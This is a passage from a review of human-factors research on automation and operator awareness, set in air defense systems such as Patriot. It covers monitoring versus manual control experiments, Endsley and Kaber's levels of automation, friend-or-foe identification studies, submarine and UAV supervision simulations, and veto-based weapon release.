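If lost feedback is the main problem, designers could restore awareness by showing more of what the machine is doing while leaving it in control. In a presentation for NASA, Wickens suggested that such transparency might be a "free lunch", improving people's response to failures without reducing the benefits of automation. A better display will help less if the main problem is passive processing, because the operator still has nothing to decide. Researchers could separate the two effects by varying the display and the operator's role independently.

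### Not understanding the automation

Operators can also know the situation well but misunderstand the machine. Endsley illustrates this with questions operators ask, such as "What is it doing now?" and "Why is it doing that?" Another of Endsley's examples is an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew entered the letter R into the navigation computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned away from Cali. The pilots took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. They turned back toward their course but kept descending, without realizing how close they were to the mountains.

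Endsley attributes poor mental models of automation to complicated systems, badly designed displays and too little training, especially on modes that crews rarely use. Hawley and colleagues add that operators struggle to form a model when their job is a mix of tasks left over from automation, with no clear logic connecting them.

Even a well-trained operator may be unable to check the computer's reasoning as it happens, because the computer weighs more factors and works faster. Bainbridge thought the operator could then judge only whether a decision seemed acceptable. She proposed making the computer decide by methods and at a speed that a person could follow, even if this was less efficient. Her solution would be hard to apply during a missile attack.

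If a weak mental model is the main cause, mistakes should cluster in rare modes and ambiguous cases, and teaching operators the software's rules should help even if they get no more control. Ordinary questions about the position and speed of aircraft could fail to reveal the problem, since an operator might answer them all correctly and still be surprised by what the system fires at.

### Two meanings of "the loop"

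The phrase "out of the loop" makes it easy to confuse a lack of control with a lack of information. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that a control loop carries readings from sensors to a controller and instructions from the controller back to the machinery. A person kept "in the loop" by colleagues receives information but does not normally have to act on it. The paper mainly criticizes promoters of AI decision systems for using "human in the loop" to suggest safety without explaining what the human can see or change.

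Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment pointed to passive processing as the most likely cause of lost awareness. Wilson and colleagues argue that Endsley and Kiris were writing primarily about an information loop. This reading is questionable, because passive processing can reduce what people know even when all the information is in front of them.

Wilson and colleagues also object that most decision systems contain no loop. This objection does not apply to Patriot, where the computer steers the radar, receives its readings and uses them to guide the missile. But the two meanings still need separating, because an operator in automatic mode can receive plenty of information while taking almost no part in control. Writers on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now use the theory too, including Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out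 of the Loop*.

### When automation could raise awareness

Automation might also leave an operator knowing more. Because attention is limited, an operator busy with one engagement may miss everything else in the sky. If the computer handled that engagement, the operator could follow the wider situation.

Bainbridge reviewed some early evidence for this. Ephrath and Young found that manual control gave better results than an autopilot on a single simple control task, but worse results in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions, which the autopilot was presumably dealing with. They reported planning more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they no longer had to fly by hand. Neither result directly measures situation awareness.

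Endsley and Kaber measured situation awareness in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, and found lower workload and higher awareness when the computer chose between options. This fits poorly with the passive-processing explanation, which implies that people lose awareness when they stop making decisions. The result is also notable because both researchers had argued for keeping operators involved.

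The two predictions are compatible if they apply under different conditions. Automation should raise awareness when manual work would overload the operator, provided that the operator uses the freed attention to follow the same situation and the displays allow it. It should lower awareness when the workload is already light, or when the operator's attention goes to another task or to daydreaming. In air defense, an operator who fires manually during a saturation attack may see little beyond the current target, and could know more about the whole raid in automatic mode. On a long, quiet watch, the operator already has attention to spare, so automation should lower awareness.

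Operators may not use automation in the way that helps them most. In a 1972 study that Bainbridge quotes, H. W. Sinaiko observed that operators let the computer assign most of the work when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. An air-defense crew that behaved this way would watch while it had time to take part, then switch to working by hand just when it most needed to follow the overall situation.

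## Laboratory experiments comparing monitoring with active control

If controlling a system keeps people better informed than watching it, people in control should notice sooner when the system starts to behave differently. Engineers began to test this in the 1960s, with pilots and autopilots in mind. In a typical experiment, participants either steer a symbol on a screen by hand or watch an autopilot steer it. Without warning, the experimenter changes how the symbol responds and measures how long participants take to notice.

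### Two early experiments with opposite results

L. R. Young reported in 1969 that people watching took two to five times as long to notice a change as people steering. In 1975 A. R. Ephrath reported the opposite from a simulated landing, in which monitors noticed failures sooner and missed fewer. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, wrote that only these two experiments had compared the roles directly, and looked for differences between them that might explain the conflicting results.

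Young's participants steered in one dimension, and the fault changed how the controls responded. Ephrath's participants worked in two dimensions and had an extra task, and the fault pushed the aircraft gradually off its path while the controls went on working normally. Young's monitors watched the display while another person steered and adjusted to the fault, which removed much of the evidence from the screen. Ephrath's monitors watched an autopilot that did not adjust, so the error stayed in view. The pilots of the Boeing 747 over the Pacific were in the same position as Young's monitors, because their autopilot compensated for the failing engine.

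Ephrath's result also held for professional pilots. In *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on detecting failures, Gawron (2019) describes a 1977 experiment in which Ephrath and Renwick Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no outside visibility. The autopilot flew both axes, one axis or neither, at three wind strengths. Pilots took longer to detect a failure on an axis they were flying by hand, and they missed failures only on axes they were flying by hand.

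In 1975 Ephrath attributed slower detection mainly to the extra workload of flying by hand. In the 1977 data, detection time did not rise steadily with workload, and Ephrath and Curry concluded that whether the pilot or the autopilot was in control had a separate effect.

### Faster controllers, more attentive monitors

Wickens and Kessel expected both steering and watching to have advantages. A person who steers can compare their stick movements with how the symbol responds, so they should have a more exact idea of normal behavior. They can also feel their hand movements change as they adapt to a fault. A person who only watches has less to do and sees the full size of an error that nobody is correcting.

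The participants were five male students taking basic flight training. Each used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target that wandered across a small screen, or watched an autopilot do so. The researchers set the autopilot's delay for each student so that its errors were about as large as the student's own.

The joystick's position normally set mostly the cursor's speed, but after the fault it set mostly the cursor's acceleration, so the cursor kept gliding after the stick returned to the center. In the researchers' formula, the weight on acceleration jumped from 0.3 to 0.9. A student who noticed the fault pulled a trigger, which restored normal control. If the student did not react within six seconds, the computer restored it and the researchers recorded a miss. In some trials the students also had to balance a second, unstable cursor with the left hand.

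After two days of practice, each student faced 30 faults in each role at each of three workloads, for a total of 900 across all students. The students reacted considerably faster when steering than when monitoring. Wickens and Kessel describe them as only slightly less accurate when steering, using a score that combines correct detections with false alarms.

In the trials without the second cursor, the five students' raw detection rates averaged 48% of faults when steering and 69% when monitoring, and every student detected more when monitoring. They gave false alarms at about the same rate in both conditions, in 12% of the fault-free six-second intervals when steering and 14% when monitoring.

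Wickens and Kessel interpret the pattern as monitors trading speed for accuracy, since people who wait for more evidence are more often right. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the job. All the successful detections came within six seconds, so a monitor who took a second longer would still have time to act within a Patriot crew's 15-second veto period, while a controller who missed the fault would have no reason to use the veto.

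The recordings suggest why steering made people both quicker to detect a fault and more likely to miss one. When students steered, detections accumulated rapidly in the first second or two, while they were adapting their steering to the new behavior, and more slowly after that. By then they had corrected much of the error, so there was less to see on the screen. Wickens and Kessel cite J. D. McDonnell, who had earlier seen people adapt successfully to a change without detecting it.

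### What monitors gain from having been controllers

In this first experiment, the same five students alternated between roles, so when they watched the cursor they could use what they had learned by steering it. The designers pointed out this flaw, which might have led the comparison to understate the advantage of control.

Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, therefore repeated the experiment with separate groups. Eighteen male students took part in two three-day sessions. One group steered in the first session and monitored in the second, another did the reverse, and a third monitored in both. Each session had one day of training and then two days of data collection, with about 75 faults on each.

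To rank the groups, the researchers combined speed and accuracy:

score = 10 × accuracy − seconds taken to respond

Accuracy ranges from 0.5 (guessing) to 1.0 (perfect). A student with an accuracy of 0.9 who took three seconds would score 9 − 3 = 6. The researchers admitted that this weighting of speed against accuracy was somewhat arbitrary, but it does not affect the direction of the main result, because the students who steered were both faster and more accurate than those who monitored. The difference in score between the two groups was about five times as large as in the first experiment.

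The monitors did about as well as before, so almost all of the change came from the controllers doing better. Kessel and Wickens think that alternating roles had taught the first five students to rely on what they saw, even when they were steering and could have relied on the feel of their own movements. If so, alternating roles interferes with learning to control, which would be a difficulty for crews of systems like Patriot, who must be ready to do both.

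In the second session, the students who had steered for three days and now monitored did significantly better than students who were monitoring for the first time. Familiarity with the equipment does not seem to explain this, because the group that had spent the same three days monitoring did not improve from one session to the next. Monitoring experience helped much less with steering. Students who had monitored and now steered did better than beginners on the first day, but this advantage was gone by the second and was not statistically significant overall.

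Kessel and Wickens (1982) published the result in a journal article, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, and added that operators with manual experience rely on different cues when monitoring than operators without it. People who have controlled a system monitor it better, but monitoring alone leaves people little better than beginners when they have to control it. This gives some experimental support to Bainbridge's concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators.

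The groups had only about six people each, and the benefit had to last only from one session to the next. The data do not show whether it would last through a year of monitoring. The skill was also partly physical, whereas an air-defense operator would need to carry over something else, such as a sense of how aircraft behave and how the software labels them.

### When controlling helps

Wickens and Kessel first credited the controllers' advantage to the feel of the stick. According to Gawron's review, they tested this by comparing a joystick that moved freely with one that resisted with a force of 520 grams. People using the loose stick detected no fewer faults and took no longer to detect them, contrary to what the explanation predicted. The explanation may still be partly right, because people can sense their hand's position and speed even without resistance.

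In another experiment, Wickens and Kessel gave participants a second task, either mental arithmetic or steering. Mental arithmetic made monitors worse at detecting faults, but the added steering task did not. People who were already steering did worse with the added steering task. The researchers concluded that automation may shift an operator's workload from the hands to perception and thought rather than reduce it. By the same reasoning, working out a position or following a radio conversation would use capacity that an air-defense operator needs for monitoring the computer.

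The engineer William Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling a system helps people detect failures if it gives them cues that bear directly on the failure and the workload is low enough for them to use those cues. Otherwise, it only diverts attention from looking for failures. The proposal fits both sets of results. Steering a single cursor gives direct evidence of how that cursor responds, while landing an aircraft by hand in gusty wind takes much attention and gives little evidence of a slow sideways drift. Young and Ephrath, whose earlier results had been opposite, published a joint chapter that year, *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (Ephrath and Young, 1981). Bainbridge's contrast between a simple control task and a complex cockpit comes from that chapter.

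In 2019, Gawron still called the research on the question "both sparse and contradictory." Part of the difficulty is that the type of failure can matter as much as the operator's role. In a 1968 simulator study by Donald Vreuls and colleagues, pilots on final approach monitored an autopilot that could fail in several ways. They missed 5 of 216 failures (about 2%) when it began to roll or pitch the aircraft slowly, and 39 of 216 (18%) when it stopped responding. Without a warning light, they took an average of 7 seconds to notice the slow drift and nearly 16 seconds to notice the unresponsive autopilot. An air-defense computer that mislabels a friendly aircraft gives even less sign of failure, because the display looks exactly as it would if the label were right.

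Active control can improve fault detection even when the controls give no physical feedback about the fault. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people steer and manage fuel while also dealing with engine malfunctions. Participants who did the engine task themselves detected 70% of the malfunctions. Those who supervised an automated system doing the task detected less than 40% of the malfunctions it missed, and pilots in the same role detected less than 60%. The engine task consisted of reading gauges, so the feel of a control stick cannot explain the difference, and reliance on the automation is a more likely cause.

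In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot operator makes a decision but doesn't steer the missile by hand, and automatic mode involves no hand steering either. Experiments that automate decisions are therefore closer to air defense than experiments that automate steering.

### Endsley and Kiris: automating a decision

Endsley and Kiris's experiment of 1995 is the usual reference for the claim that automated decision making lowers situation awareness. Participants chose routes in a car-navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends actions by applying stored rules. They worked under one of five arrangements:

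1. The participant decided without help.
2. The system gave advice, and the participant decided.
3. The system chose a route and acted on it if the participant agreed.
4. The system chose and acted unless the participant vetoed its choice.
5. The system chose and acted by itself.

The third arrangement is management by consent, like Patriot's semi-automatic mode, and the fourth is management by exception, like its automatic mode. The experiment therefore covers the step between these two, which Hawley calls a discontinuity, as well as the larger step from no automation to full automation.

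After the participants had worked this way for some time, the expert system failed and they had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had used full automation took longer to decide than those who had been making the decisions all along. The full-automation group had also scored lower on questions about the situation while the system was still working. Participants who had kept some control lost less awareness.

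The loss was confined to Endsley's level 2, comprehension. Participants working with automation could report the basic facts about as well as those working manually, but they understood less of what the facts meant for the choice of route. This suggests they had not stopped looking at the screen or dozed off, since they would probably then have missed basic facts too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing.

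The researchers varied participants' control rather than their knowledge, so something other than the loss of understanding may have slowed the decisions. People who have not been making decisions may need a moment to readjust to making them, even if they fully understand the situation.

A Dutch experiment in a different setting supports the same conclusion. Gawron describes how José Kerstholt and Peter Passenier had 30 maritime studies students diagnose faults in a simulated ship. Some entered readings from the affected systems into a support program, which then gave advice. Others had a program that did the whole diagnosis for them. Both programs gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic one took more incorrect actions. When the researchers removed both programs, the students who had entered the readings approached problems in a more structured way. These students had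 done more work to reach the diagnosis but had no more authority than the other group. Under the passive-processing explanation, that extra work should matter.

### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

If full automation makes people passive and manual work overloads them, an intermediate level of automation might work best. To look for it, Endsley and Kaber divided control into four functions: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They assigned each function to the human, the computer or both, in ten combinations. Kaber and Endsley list them as follows.

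| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
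| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Automation does not strictly increase with each level. For example, the human and computer share selection at level 6, but the human alone selects at level 7. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is closest to level 7, and its automatic mode to level 9.

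The task happens to resemble air defense. Boxes of various colors and sizes moved at different speeds toward the center of a screen. Participants earned points for eliminating boxes before they reached the center and lost points for any that reached it. A partly eliminated box earned nothing. There were always more boxes than participants could eliminate, so they had to decide which to deal with first.

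Thirty university students each completed four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation failed three times, at random moments, and the student had to work manually for one minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked SAGAT questions. With two trials of each kind, a student could have tried at most two levels, so the results for each level come from only a few people.

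While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made the decisions and the computer helped to carry them out. They dealt with fewer at levels 4, 5, 6 and 8, where human and computer generated options together. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports in its abstract that joint generation was significantly worse than generation by either one alone. Kaber and Endsley suggest that joint generation may have overloaded the students. Comparing the computer's plans with one's own takes time, and the boxes in this task kept moving.

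The levels rank differently when judged by how many boxes reached the center. Students let the most through when they worked manually and the fewest at levels 7 and 8. Level 8 also used joint generation, which reduced the number of boxes students dealt with but did not make them overlook more. The choice of level therefore depends on whether a designer cares more about how many targets the crew engages or how many get through.

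When the automation failed, students who had been working at level 3 or level 8 recovered more slowly and then dealt with fewer boxes, although level 3 had been among the best arrangements in normal operation. At both levels, students lined up several boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think they were concentrating on future targets and paying too little attention to what was happening then, including the failure. Students who had been selecting boxes one at a time recovered better.

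The results for situation awareness contradict the simplest version of the out-of-the-loop argument. As in the navigation experiment, the groups differed only in comprehension, but here comprehension was higher at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, which include full automation and where the student was not solely responsible for selecting. Students at those levels understood the priorities and progress of the tasks better than students working manually.

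The difference in workload could explain why automation lowered comprehension in one experiment and raised it in the other. Participants choosing routes had time to think, while those facing more boxes than anyone could eliminate had little attention to spare until the computer took over choosing for them. However, nobody varied the workload within a single experiment to test this explanation, and the two tasks differed in many other ways.

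Students working at level 8 understood the situation comparatively well but still recovered poorly when the automation failed. Anyone who judged an air-defense console by SAGAT scores alone could therefore choose a design that leaves crews slow to take over.

The comparison closest to Patriot's two modes counts against the view that human selection keeps people in the loop. Comprehension was better at level 9, where the computer selected, than at level 7, where the student did. Performance did not differ significantly between the two levels, but with so few students per level, that result means little. The difference in comprehension deserves more weight because it was large enough to show up even in a small sample.

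Other comparisons of several degrees of automation have not settled which is best. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that the few systematic studies gave mixed results, although researchers had assumed that a medium degree would keep most of the benefits and prevent out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity. Later researchers therefore pooled the studies in a 2014 analysis.

### Short trials with frequent failures

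In these experiments, the researchers decided who would control and who would watch, so when monitors respond more slowly, their role is the likely cause. In Kessel and Wickens's experiment, the group that monitored throughout also shows the effect of six days of practice alone. In a real unit, the crew members who rely most on automation may differ from the others in skill, fatigue or workload, and nobody can fully separate those differences from the effect of the automation.

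The size of the effect is much harder to apply elsewhere. Wickens and Kessel's students faced a fault about every 30 seconds, and Endsley and Kaber's students spent three minutes out of ten in manual control. Researchers choose such rates to get more measurements from each participant. But participants who expect a failure at any moment have good reason to keep watching and stay ready to take over. A Patriot operator may see the software work correctly for months, so these experiments probably understate how often such an operator would miss a failure.

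The participants were mostly students who had learned the task within a day or so, which could bias the results in the other direction. Beginners at Endsley and Kiris's navigation task had no familiar situations to recognize, so they may have needed to work through each decision to understand it. An experienced operator might understand the same display at a glance, without making any decisions. The experiment with professional pilots favored monitoring, but the pilots also had a harder task than the students tracking a cursor, so their experience may not be the reason.

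Researchers can learn little about skill decay from participants who have practiced for only a day or so, because they have little skill to lose.

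## Experiments with simulated military tasks

Tasks such as following a cursor or clearing colored boxes leave out much of what makes air defense difficult. An operator has to judge from conflicting evidence whether an aircraft is friendly, and a mistake can kill people on the operator's own side. Since the 1980s, researchers have built simplified military tasks around such judgments and varied how much of the work the computer does.

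### Friend or foe

Around the time the U.S. Army fielded Patriot, its research institute for the behavioral sciences paid for an experiment on how people and computers should share identification. The crew made almost all identifications in the older Hawk missile system, while the computer made almost all of them in Patriot. Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick looked for a better arrangement between these two extremes in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (1985).

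The 24 paid participants, recruited from local schools and universities, watched aircraft symbols move down a screen for about a minute until the aircraft came within range. Half the aircraft were friendly and half hostile. The computer used only four cues, such as whether an aircraft was in a safe-passage corridor, and each cue correctly indicated whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile 60% of the time. A fifth cue, the side of the screen the aircraft was on, was correct 76% of the time, and participants had to learn from experience how useful it was. Real crews can also have information their computer lacks, such as the radio report about the damaged fighter in the earlier example.

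The cues were independent, so an ideal observer could combine them by multiplying odds. An ordinary cue changes the odds by a factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and the fifth cue by 0.76 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 3.2. If three ordinary cues suggest a friend and one suggests an enemy, the net odds are 1.5² = 2.25 in favor of a friend, so a fifth cue that suggests an enemy outweighs them. The observer should decide against the fifth cue only when all four ordinary cues contradict it, because their combined odds are then 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1.

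Every participant worked under three conditions. In the manual condition, they identified every aircraft themselves. In the override condition (management by exception), the computer labeled every aircraft and destroyed those labeled hostile unless the participant reversed the label. In the screening condition, the computer labeled an aircraft only if at least three of its four cues agreed, and marked the rest with a question mark for the participant to decide.

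The main analysis covered the roughly one-third of aircraft for which the computer's cues were split two against two. The computer could only guess at these, and the best decision was to follow the fifth cue. The table shows how often the decision was the best one available.

| Aircraft on screen | Manual | Screening | Override | Computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74.6% | 72.2% | 71.7% | 50% |
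| 15 | 61.3% | 70.9% | 64.5% | 50% |

The best decision was sometimes incorrect because the fifth cue was wrong 24% of the time. Participants who made the best decision 70.9% of the time would have identified about 61% of these aircraft correctly.

With six aircraft on the display, the three arrangements that involved a person did about equally well. With fifteen, people working manually did significantly worse than people whose computer screened the aircraft. The override condition fell in between, and its difference from screening was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.074).

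Screening may have remained effective at the higher load because it kept participants' workload close to that of the lighter manual condition, in which aircraft arrived every 11 seconds. At the higher load, a new aircraft appeared every 4 seconds, but only about 35% had evenly split cues, so participants had to make a decision about every 4 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 11 seconds.

The analysis is biased toward screening, however, because it counted only the aircraft that the screening computer flagged. When three ordinary cues were wrong and one was right, the computer attached a confident label, and participants had to distrust the label without prompting. A returning fighter labeled as hostile would be an example. Chinnis and colleagues also didn't measure situation awareness or make the computer fail, and the penalty for shooting down a friend was no greater than for letting an enemy through.

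### Status information and recommendations

In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury compared types of computer aid in an aircraft identification task. Some participants received information about an aircraft's status, some received a recommended action, and some received both. When the aid was wrong, it hurt the performance of participants who had only the status information less than that of the others.

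Operators who know an aircraft's status still have to work out what to do, and may notice as they do so that something doesn't fit, but they can skip that step if they are told to fire. This is consistent with the passive-processing explanation, but reliance would produce the same result, because an operator who follows a wrong recommendation takes a wrong action.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman reached a similar result in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One form of automation organized the relevant information, and three others suggested decisions. The automation was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

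People made decisions faster with reliable automation than without it. When the more reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell more under all three forms of decision automation than under automation that only organized information. When the less reliable aid was wrong, performance suffered under both kinds of automation. The researchers recommended letting operators inspect the underlying data if designers cannot guarantee that decision automation will be perfect.

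The results at the two reliability levels give some support to the idea that people rely more on a computer with a better record, though even the better aid was wrong one time in five. The experiment also measured how people responded to bad advice, not whether they could resume manual control, so it only partly tests the second claim.

### Automation in a two-person team

Members of an air-defense crew also have to share information. In *Effects of Automation of Information-Processing Functions on Teamwork*, Wright and Kaber (2005) had 40 two-person teams, each using two networked computers, defend a home base from enemy aircraft. The computers assisted with different combinations of gathering information, analyzing it and selecting decisions, and the task was either easy or difficult.

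When computers gathered more of the information automatically, teammates passed on more information for each request, which suggests that they volunteered facts more often. Doing so could save the returning fighter in the earlier example. Observers rated the teams' coordination more highly when analysis was automatic. When computers reduced the need for constant verbal updates, teams had more time to discuss the wider situation and plan.

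Wright and Kaber found that automatic decision selection made teams more effective only when the task was easy, and that it increased their workload. A recommendation takes time to read and check, and two people may have to agree on it. The result fits poorly with the argument that automation helps most in a saturation attack. However, Wright and Kaber tested computers that assisted a team, and a system that fires by itself might affect workload differently.

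### The submarine experiments

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has run the most systematic series of experiments, using the same kind of simulated submarine work as in its comparison of SAGAT and SPAM. Participants classify contacts from their movements and mark each one's closest point of approach to the submarine. Across the series, the researchers extended automation from handling information to recommending actions and finally to carrying them out.

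In *Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management*, Chen, Visser and colleagues (2017) began with automation that helped to gather and analyze information but made no decisions. When it ran continuously, participants performed better and reported less workload than participants without automation, but their situation awareness was worse. They also did worse on a task that required similar thinking about the contacts but was not automated.

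Across three experiments, no form of automation caused a significant return-to-manual deficit, although under the usual argument these participants should have struggled when the automation stopped.

Awareness scores poorly predicted how well people took over, as with Endsley and Kaber's students at level 8, although the mismatch was in the opposite direction. This may be because contacts in the submarine task change slowly and remain on the screen, so a participant who has lost track has time to look again. A Patriot operator has less opportunity to look again.

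The result also complicates the common advice to automate the handling of information and leave decisions to people, because participants made every decision themselves and still lost awareness. If passive processing was responsible, it must have affected how they handled information before deciding. A person who doesn't have to compare a contact's positions over time may never learn how it has been moving.

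In *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation*, Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues (2020) compared this kind of automation directly with automation that recommended decisions. The participants were undergraduates. Late in the task, the automation either disappeared without warning or gave incorrect advice.

Automating information moderately improved performance and again reduced situation awareness. Recommendations improved performance further and lowered workload without further reducing awareness. Both kinds of automation harmed performance on the remaining manual task about equally. Participants were able to return to manual control when they knew the automation had stopped, and they also coped when the computer recommended the wrong decision.

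These results suggest that a designer who had already automated the analysis would lose little by adding recommendations. This conflicts with the finding by Crocoll and Coury, and by Rovira and colleagues, that wrong recommendations do more harm than faulty information. Differences between the tasks could explain the conflict, because the submarine participants had longer to examine each contact, while a person making a quick targeting decision has a stronger reason to accept the computer's choice.

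In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?*, Tatasciore and colleagues made the comparison that most resembles the one between Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. Some participants received recommended actions, some had a computer that carried out the actions, and some had no automation. Late in the task, the computer began recommending incorrect classifications of contacts to the first group and entering incorrect ones itself for the second.

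Participants who received recommendations performed better on the automated work and reported less workload than those without automation, but they did worse on the task that remained manual. Participants for whom the computer carried out the actions also had less workload, and the automated work was perfect by default until the automation failed. They showed no measurable decline in awareness, performance on the remaining manual task or return-to-manual performance.

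However, they were less likely to notice the failure than participants who received recommendations. Immediately after the failure, they also classified contacts less accurately than participants who had worked manually throughout. They were slower to realize that they had to take over, but could do the task once they did.

This is the most important result of the series for air defense, because a crew trained to take over smoothly gains little if nobody sees that the computer has mislabeled an aircraft. Having to respond to each recommendation may prompt the operator to at least glance at the evidence, and that prompt is missing when the computer acts by itself. The awareness scores did not reveal the difference between the two arrangements, so evaluators who only asked operators what they knew would have judged the fully automatic one safe.

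The late failure was also more realistic than the frequent failures in the early tracking experiments. But a first failure can surprise each participant only once, so such an experiment needs many participants to measure the detection rate precisely.

Other simulations have found the return-to-manual deficit that is missing here. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people managed faults with an occasionally unreliable aid. About half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had worked with the highest level of automation did worse when they returned to manual control. Whether people can take over evidently depends on the task as well as the automation.

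The same Australian group has since studied what predicts or prevents such failures in related tasks. In *Return-to-Manual Performance Can Be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) used simulated air traffic control with an aid that sometimes missed a conflict between aircraft. Participants with average or higher trust in the automation were slower to intervene when the aid failed if their own trust had risen beforehand. Changes in workload had no such effect. This suggests that, at least in that task, the slower intervention came from reliance on the aid rather than a lack of spare attention.

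In *Transparency Improves the Accuracy of Automation Use, but Automation Confidence Information Does Not*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) studied people who accepted or rejected a computer's choice of unmanned vehicle for a mission. Showing more of the computer's reasoning helped participants tell good advice from bad and decide faster. Information about the computer's confidence had no overall benefit. The first result supports Wickens's suggestion that transparency might be a "free lunch". However, the participants had to judge recommendations, and people who are not asked for a decision may not read the explanation.

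### Who releases the weapon

If the main danger is that operators stop checking a computer that acts by itself, designers might automate every step before the launch and leave the launch to a person. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested this division with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. Their flight experience averaged 1,183 hours and ranged from just under 100 to 5,500. The military task was one that few pilots would have practiced.

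Each pilot followed a flight path, watched lights and gauges for abnormal readings, and attacked ground targets. The pilots always did the flying and monitoring by hand. In the partly automated condition, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. In the fully automated condition, the computer also released the weapon. The pilots also completed manual trials.

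Pilots responded to abnormal readings in an average of 3.28 seconds when they kept control of the final release and 3.81 seconds under full automation. Neither time differed significantly from that in the manual trials. Hancock reports that the pilots followed the flight path most accurately under full automation and least accurately when working manually, but the average errors printed in the article are smaller for manual trials than for automated ones.

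Hancock takes the half-second difference as support for letting pilots keep control of the weapon, but the evidence for this is thin. The difference was in how quickly pilots responded to the lights and gauges, which doesn't directly show whether they would stop a wrong launch. The pilots under full automation also had the extra job of counting the targets the computer destroyed correctly, because they knew they would have to report the number, and this alone could have slowed them.

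The experiment did test failure detection. On the last target of each automated trial, the computer selected the wrong weapon, and under full automation all but one of the pilots accounted for this in their count. This seems to contradict the submarine experiments, but the counting instruction gave the pilots a reason to check every shot, and each fully automated trial had only six targets in six minutes. The result may be better evidence that a specific checking task keeps people attentive for a few minutes. Bainbridge's doubts about log-keeping suggest that the effect could fade over a long watch.

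### Supervising several unmanned aircraft

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had each operator supervise four simulated unmanned aircraft on a mission against enemy air defenses. The operator had to get each aircraft to its targets within set times while plans changed. One half-hour session included 7 unexpected events, and the other included 13.

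Twelve people took part, including students, reserve-officer trainees and active-duty personnel. Each worked with one of four versions of the display:

- a table of times and required actions
- the same information as a color-coded timeline
- a timeline that also predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes
- a timeline with a computer that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it

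In the last version, the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. That is twice the time Cummings and colleagues gave for a Patriot crew, in a simulation that ran about four times faster than real time.

When plans changed often, people with the predictions and recommendations performed worst. They kept asking for later deadlines to relieve busy periods that the computer had forecast, and neglected the aircraft that needed attention right then. They also treated forecasts for 10 to 15 minutes ahead as if they were as certain as those for the next five. The extra planning help had drawn their attention away from the current situation, much as Kaber and Endsley thought advance queuing had done to their students.

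People whose computer fired by itself scored highest on questions about the current situation, although the difference between the versions was only marginally significant (p = 0.084). They were no better at projecting what would happen next. As in the box-clearing experiment, the computer may have left people free to watch the rest of the task by taking over some of the work.

Chat messages sometimes cancelled a target, and the operator then had to make sure no aircraft attacked it. The 12 participants wrongly destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busier session and one in the quieter session. Those using the self-firing timeline destroyed more of them than those using either of the other timelines. Cummings and Mitchell interpreted this as automation bias, a failure to look for evidence that the computer is wrong, and advised against management by exception where a mistaken launch would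 have serious consequences.

These errors are weak support for that advice, though it may still be sound. People using the plain table had to fire every weapon themselves, yet they also destroyed more cancelled targets than those using the other timelines, so complacency about automatic firing cannot explain the whole pattern. The differences between versions were not significant, and each group had only three people, so one person overlooking the chat window could have changed a group's result.

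Earlier studies of the same kind of work also had mixed results. Cummings and Mitchell describe two by Ruff and colleagues, in which people supervised several unmanned aircraft. Management by consent gave the best situation awareness and performance in the first study but not in the second.

Automation can also slow people down when they check its work. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes a U.S. Air Force experiment in which participants rerouted one or three simulated aircraft at three levels of automation. Participants took longer when automation was high because they spent time verifying what the imperfect aid had done. A careful air defense operator might likewise use up the time allowed for a veto.

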